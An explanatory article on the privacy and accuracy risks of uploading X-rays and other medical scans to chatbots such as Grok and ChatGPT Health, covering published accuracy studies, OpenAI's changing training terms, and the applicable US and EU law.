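Cropping and masking help only before a picture leaves the user's phone. After that, the user depends on the company's rules, which the company can change. Elon Musk has urged people to send their scans to Grok, the chatbot on his social network X, and many have done so in public posts. OpenAI added a health feature to ChatGPT with detailed privacy promises and weakened one of them within four months.

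### Musk asks for X-rays

On 29 October 2024, Musk invited X users to submit "x-ray, PET, MRI or other medical images" to Grok and called it "already quite accurate". When someone asked about blood tests, he replied that Grok could read those too. The post had at least 41 million views about a week later, according to *Musk's Grok AI Faces Risks Over Unlicensed Medical and Legal Claims* (Sparks, 2024).

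The Star's *Elon Musk asked people to upload their health data. X users obliged*, a reprint from *The New York Times*, describes how users responded to Musk's request. One user posted a brain scan and wrote that Grok's reading of the tumour was "not bad at all". Another reported that Grok had mistaken a broken clavicle for a dislocated shoulder. Some doctors also tested Grok to see whether its readings matched their own findings.

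Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X*, reports that Grok mistook a textbook case of tuberculosis for a herniated disc or a narrowed spinal canal, and a mammogram of a benign cyst for an image of testicles. Other users said it had identified breast cancer or analysed their blood tests correctly.

Musk also wanted the images to train Grok. Ryan Tarzy, who runs a medical imaging company, objected that people who volunteer their scans on X don't represent patients in general. Posted scans also often lack a confirmed diagnosis, so a model may learn little from them about the correct answer.

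Musk renewed the call on 3 January 2026, writing "Try it!" above a video in which he said he hadn't seen Grok be wrong yet, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges Everyone to 'Try' Grok*. Users had posted mistakes more than a year earlier. One person replied that Grok had suggested a feeding tube for their dying partner, who then recovered. Musk said that neither his doctors nor Grok had found anything on his own MRI. That is weak evidence of Grok's accuracy, because a chatbot that called every scan normal would also have agreed with his doctors.

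These stories can't show how accurate Grok was, because nobody knows how many people submitted scans, and people are much more likely to post about a spectacular success or failure than an ordinary answer.

### How Grok did in controlled tests

Two studies compared Grok with specialists on scans.

| Test | Grok | Best other model | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 brain and spine cases | 9% (Grok-2-vision) | 35% (Gemini 2.0) | 86% |
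| 50 difficult X-rays, CT and MRI scans | 12% (Grok-4) | 30% (GPT-5) | 83% |

The brain and spine cases come from Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*. The models and the neuroradiologists received the same images and a history averaging about nine words. Raters judged that 45% of Grok's diagnoses could cause harm, most often by delaying treatment, compared with 15% of the neuroradiologists'. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because a neuroradiologist had picked images that clearly showed the disease. A patient with several hundred MRI slices wouldn't know which ones to send.

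Grok-2-vision dates from around the time of Musk's first invitation, so 9% is a fair figure to set against "already quite accurate".

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested Grok-4 through its ordinary web page, as a patient would use it. They prompted it to give a single diagnosis without expressing doubt. They deliberately chose hard cases, on which trainee radiologists scored only 45%, so Grok-4 would probably do better on a simple fracture.

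A third study, *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, found that Gemini was the best overall of three chatbots at telling diseased slices of brain MRI from healthy ones. Rogelberg reports that Grok was the most effective of the three at finding disease in the 35,711 slices, but the study found that Grok did best only when disease was present and raised more false alarms on healthy slices.

Grok has also had trouble with anatomy. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, Sivri, Ozden and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots to name structures on 30 X-rays, and SuperGrok 4 did significantly worse than ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Grok 4.1 did well in the small Istanbul test of children's rashes. These versions are now old, and a current Grok may well be more accurate.

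### Posting a scan and uploading it in private

Anyone can view and copy a scan that a user posts on X, and deleting the post doesn't remove the copies. Tarzy points out that many scans have the patient's personal details "burned in" to the picture.

The Star gives the example of a future employer or insurer finding a PET scan that shows early signs of Alzheimer's disease. US law bans some discrimination based on health or genetics, but the protections have gaps for life and long-term care insurance. A person who posts such a scan at 45 might need either kind of insurance decades later.

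A private upload reaches far fewer people than a public post. Only the company, its suppliers, and anyone who can force or trick them into handing it over can get it. For most patients, this is a much smaller risk, but they still have to trust the company's policy. In its 2024 policy, X ruled out selling user data but allowed sharing it with "related companies". X also said that it did not aim to collect health data, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's invitation.

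Sharing a chatbot conversation can also make it public. In August 2025, *Forbes* reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including some uploaded files, after users pressed "share". Many of those users probably thought they were sending a link to one person.

### What ChatGPT Health offers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). It began with a small group of users and a waiting list. More than 40 million people a day were already asking ChatGPT for health advice, and many were uploading test results, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

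ChatGPT Health was originally a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could upload photos and files and connect Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. Adults in the United States could also connect their medical records through the company b.well. Health could use information from a person's ordinary chats, but information in Health did not pass to those chats. OpenAI promised in *What is ChatGPT Health?* not to train its foundation models on chats, files or memories from this space. That promise covered uploaded X-rays because they were files.

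Among people with access to the separate health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). On 23 July, the company therefore began releasing a redesigned version to US adults, in which ChatGPT can use connected health data in any conversation. A lawsuit filed the day before had sought to block the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).

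The redesign is convenient because ChatGPT can consider a user's food allergy when recommending restaurants, without the user having to mention it. But a patient who connects medical records to understand a blood test may not expect ChatGPT to use them when suggesting where to eat.

Users can now connect Apple Health or Health Connect on Android, along with records from many US hospitals and from the healthcare companies One Medical and Function Health. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, describes the feature as support for medical care, not a tool for diagnosis or treatment. Chats and files from the January version remain in a separate project that keeps its memories apart from the rest of ChatGPT.

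OpenAI encrypts all chats in storage and in transit, and adds further encryption for connected data. This protects the data if someone intercepts it or steals a disk, but doesn't hide it from OpenAI, whose systems have to decrypt a scan before a model can process it. The company also runs extra checks before ChatGPT sends health information, such as a training plan for the user's running partner, to another service.

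ChatGPT's default permission setting for connected data has become looser since July. At launch, ChatGPT asked by default before using the data. By late November the default was "Allow low-risk actions", which comes after "Always ask" and "Allow read actions" in the menu. ChatGPT can therefore probably read connected records without asking each time, unless the user picks a stricter setting.

### What changed about training in November

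In July, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that used connected health data, "regardless of the model-training setting" a user had chosen. It dropped that promise when it updated its privacy notice on 19 November. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reported the change in early December, and the current help page confirms it.

| Content | July 2026 | Since November 2026 |
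|---|---|---|
| Medical records and Apple Health data that the user has synced | No training | No training |
| Conversations that draw on synced data | No training | Depends on the user's setting |
| Other conversations, including health questions | Depends on the user's setting | Depends on the user's setting |

Seugling notes that the setting, called "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts. A user who has never opened the settings was therefore excluded before the change and is now included. The change also covers "content derived from" synced data, so if ChatGPT summarises a synced biopsy result in a chat, OpenAI may train on the summary but not on the hospital's record.

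OpenAI doesn't mention images in its answer about training, so its policy on an uploaded X-ray has to be inferred from the rules for conversations. The cautious assumption is that an attached picture counts as part of the conversation. The July promise never covered people who upload an X-ray to an ordinary chat without using connected data, so the November change didn't affect them. If the chat also draws on synced records, the conversation lost its protection in November.

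OpenAI doesn't train directly on a scan report that arrives through a hospital connection, because the report is a synced record. If the patient photographs the same report and attaches it to a chat, the photo is an upload, and it is safest to assume that OpenAI can train on it if the patient's training setting allows it.

OpenAI also doesn't say on the help page whether the new rule applies to conversations from before 19 November, which matters to anyone who connected their records in July because of the promise. The obvious step is to turn the setting off, which doesn't make the answers worse.

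### How other companies' terms compare

Google, Anthropic and xAI also used some consumer chats for training in 2025, but their terms differed on how much choice users had and how long the companies kept chats. Google warned Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. It could keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even after users deleted their activity.

Anthropic began asking Claude users in autumn 2025 whether it could train on their chats. It kept chats for up to five years if they agreed and normally for 30 days after deletion if they declined. X used public posts and conversations with Grok for training unless users opted out in the settings.

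These terms covered consumer chats in general, not scans specifically. They may have changed since, as OpenAI's did, so a user should check the current settings before uploading anything medical.

### Following one X-ray after the upload

Suppose a woman photographs her chest X-ray, with her name and date of birth in the corner, and asks ChatGPT whether it shows pneumonia. The photo stays in her chat history until she deletes the chat.

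OpenAI said in the June 2026 version of its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) that a limited number of staff and outside contractors might access data from its health features to make its models safer, unless the user had opted out. It listed fraud, misuse and legal obligations as further reasons for using the data. Encryption doesn't prevent this access, because the company grants it deliberately.

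Contractors who handle images have leaked them before. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers labelling pictures from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had posted some of them in online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the recording, but the case shows that images can leak through a supplier the user has never heard of.

If the training setting is on, the company may use a user's conversation to train its models. A model is unlikely to exactly reproduce a single X-ray from its training data, but deleting the chat afterwards doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

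OpenAI says that it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. If a user disconnects their hospital account, OpenAI deletes the synced records, also within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already quoted from them stays in the user's chat history. The user has to delete those conversations and any saved memories separately.

A court can also stop a company from deleting chats. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September. The affected users were not parties to the case, and no setting would have exempted their chats. In the June notice, OpenAI also reserved the right to disclose health data to meet a legal obligation, to protect its own rights, or as part of a business deal.

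If hackers stole the X-ray, the name in the corner would immediately connect it to her. She can prevent that by cropping out the name before uploading the picture.

Although the scans in their test were already anonymous, Datta and colleagues switched off data sharing, used temporary chats where they could, and deleted the history before moving on to the next case. A patient can take the same precautions in about a minute.

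### Which privacy laws apply

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and some of the companies that work for them. A hospital must protect its copy of a patient's X-ray, but if the patient downloads the file and sends it to a chatbot, HIPAA doesn't cover the chatbot company's copy.

OpenAI confirms that HIPAA doesn't apply to Health in ChatGPT, and it sells hospitals and clinicians separate products that support HIPAA compliance. OpenAI could therefore handle the same X-ray under different rules, depending on whether the patient or her doctor uploaded it.

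Other US laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, including by breaking its privacy promises. It has also warned that quietly loosening a privacy policy and applying the new terms to data already collected may be unfair or deceptive. Whether OpenAI's November change raises that problem depends on how it treats older conversations and how clearly it told users.

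A separate FTC rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach, which can include the company itself sharing data without permission. The rule covers electronic health records that can draw on several sources. ChatGPT with connected hospital records seems to fit that description, but a single X-ray uploaded to an ordinary chat might not.

Washington and Nevada have laws on consumer health data, and OpenAI acknowledges that these may cover some information from its health features. Washington's law is stronger for patients. It requires consent for collecting health data beyond what the requested service needs, and it lets individuals sue. Patients in states without such a law have much less legal protection.

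In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which a company may not process without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. This category includes X-rays, as well as a photo of a rash that someone sends with a question about eczema. People also have a right to ask for deletion, but that right is hard to apply once a company has trained a model on the data.

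OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT Health in the EU, but people there can still upload a scan to ordinary ChatGPT. The GDPR then applies to OpenAI even though the user chose to upload the scan.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Medical-device law, rather than privacy law, covers whether a chatbot can read a scan. Whether a product falls under it depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. In the United States, Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals and is not intended to analyse medical images. In the EU, software intended to inform diagnosis generally needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale.

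A company can try to stay outside these rules by calling its chatbot a general-purpose tool. OpenAI says its health feature isn't intended for diagnosis. But Musk said in the video he reposted in January 2026 that Grok "will give you a medical diagnosis" from an X-ray or MRI. Regulators can treat a company's public statements as evidence of intended use, so his words could matter more than a disclaimer in the terms of service.

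Under this approach, two chatbots could read the same X-ray equally badly, and the one advertised more modestly would face lighter regulation. The approach also leaves patients with little protection if a company says its chatbot doesn't diagnose but the chatbot answers "this looks like pneumonia".

Sparks argues that Grok may also have broken Texas law on practising medicine without a licence. The law covers anyone who diagnoses disease and charges for it, even indirectly, and until December 2024 only paying X users had access to Grok. Texas also restricts companies from practising medicine, because they might interfere with a doctor's judgment. The argument is plausible but untested, and the point about payment became weaker once X opened Grok to free users.

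Several lawsuits in 2026 accuse OpenAI of giving dangerous health advice. Tanatarova (2026) doesn't mention any images in her summary of them in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, so the cases offer little guidance on who is liable when a chatbot misreads a scan.

### Why patients upload images anyway

Many patients can open their test results online before a doctor has explained them. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar phrase at any hour or suggest what to ask at the next appointment. It may also be the only second opinion available to someone who can't afford another specialist.

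Surveys show that using AI for health information is now common in the US. Tanatarova cites a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In another KFF survey, 29% used chatbots for health information at least monthly. In an October Pew Research Center survey, about 78% of Americans were open to AI explaining medical information to patients, while 51% worried about privacy and security. These figures cover health questions in general, so the share who upload images is probably much smaller.

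Peter Chang, a radiology researcher at the University of California, Irvine, called ChatGPT Health a "step in the right direction" in Scientific American's *OpenAI Would Like You to Share Your Health Data*. But he advised people to treat its answers as a starting point rather than follow them exactly.

Patients also have a right to decide what to do with their own scans. Some want to contribute to better medical AI, which Bradley Malin, a biomedical informatics professor at Vanderbilt University, calls "information altruism". This is a good argument against banning uploads. But the argument depends on patients knowing what they are agreeing to, and OpenAI's users couldn't have known in July what its terms would be in November. A company that relies on patient choice should ask patients again before it uses their old conversations in a new way.

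The benefits of explanation are also easier to defend than those of having a chatbot read the scan itself. A dentist told Tanatarova that some patients now arrive worried about expensive treatment because a chatbot commented on a photo of their teeth. A dark spot that the chatbot took for decay may be only a stain. Patients who can't get an appointment have the strongest reason to ask a chatbot, but they have no one to correct that mistake.

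A patient can often get most of a chatbot's help without sending the scan. A radiologist has usually written a report, and the patient can paste in its findings, leaving out the name, date of birth and hospital number. The chatbot then explains the radiologist's reading of the image instead of producing its own. If the patient doubts the report, a second radiologist should look at the full set of images, because a chatbot with only the text can't tell whether the first one missed something.
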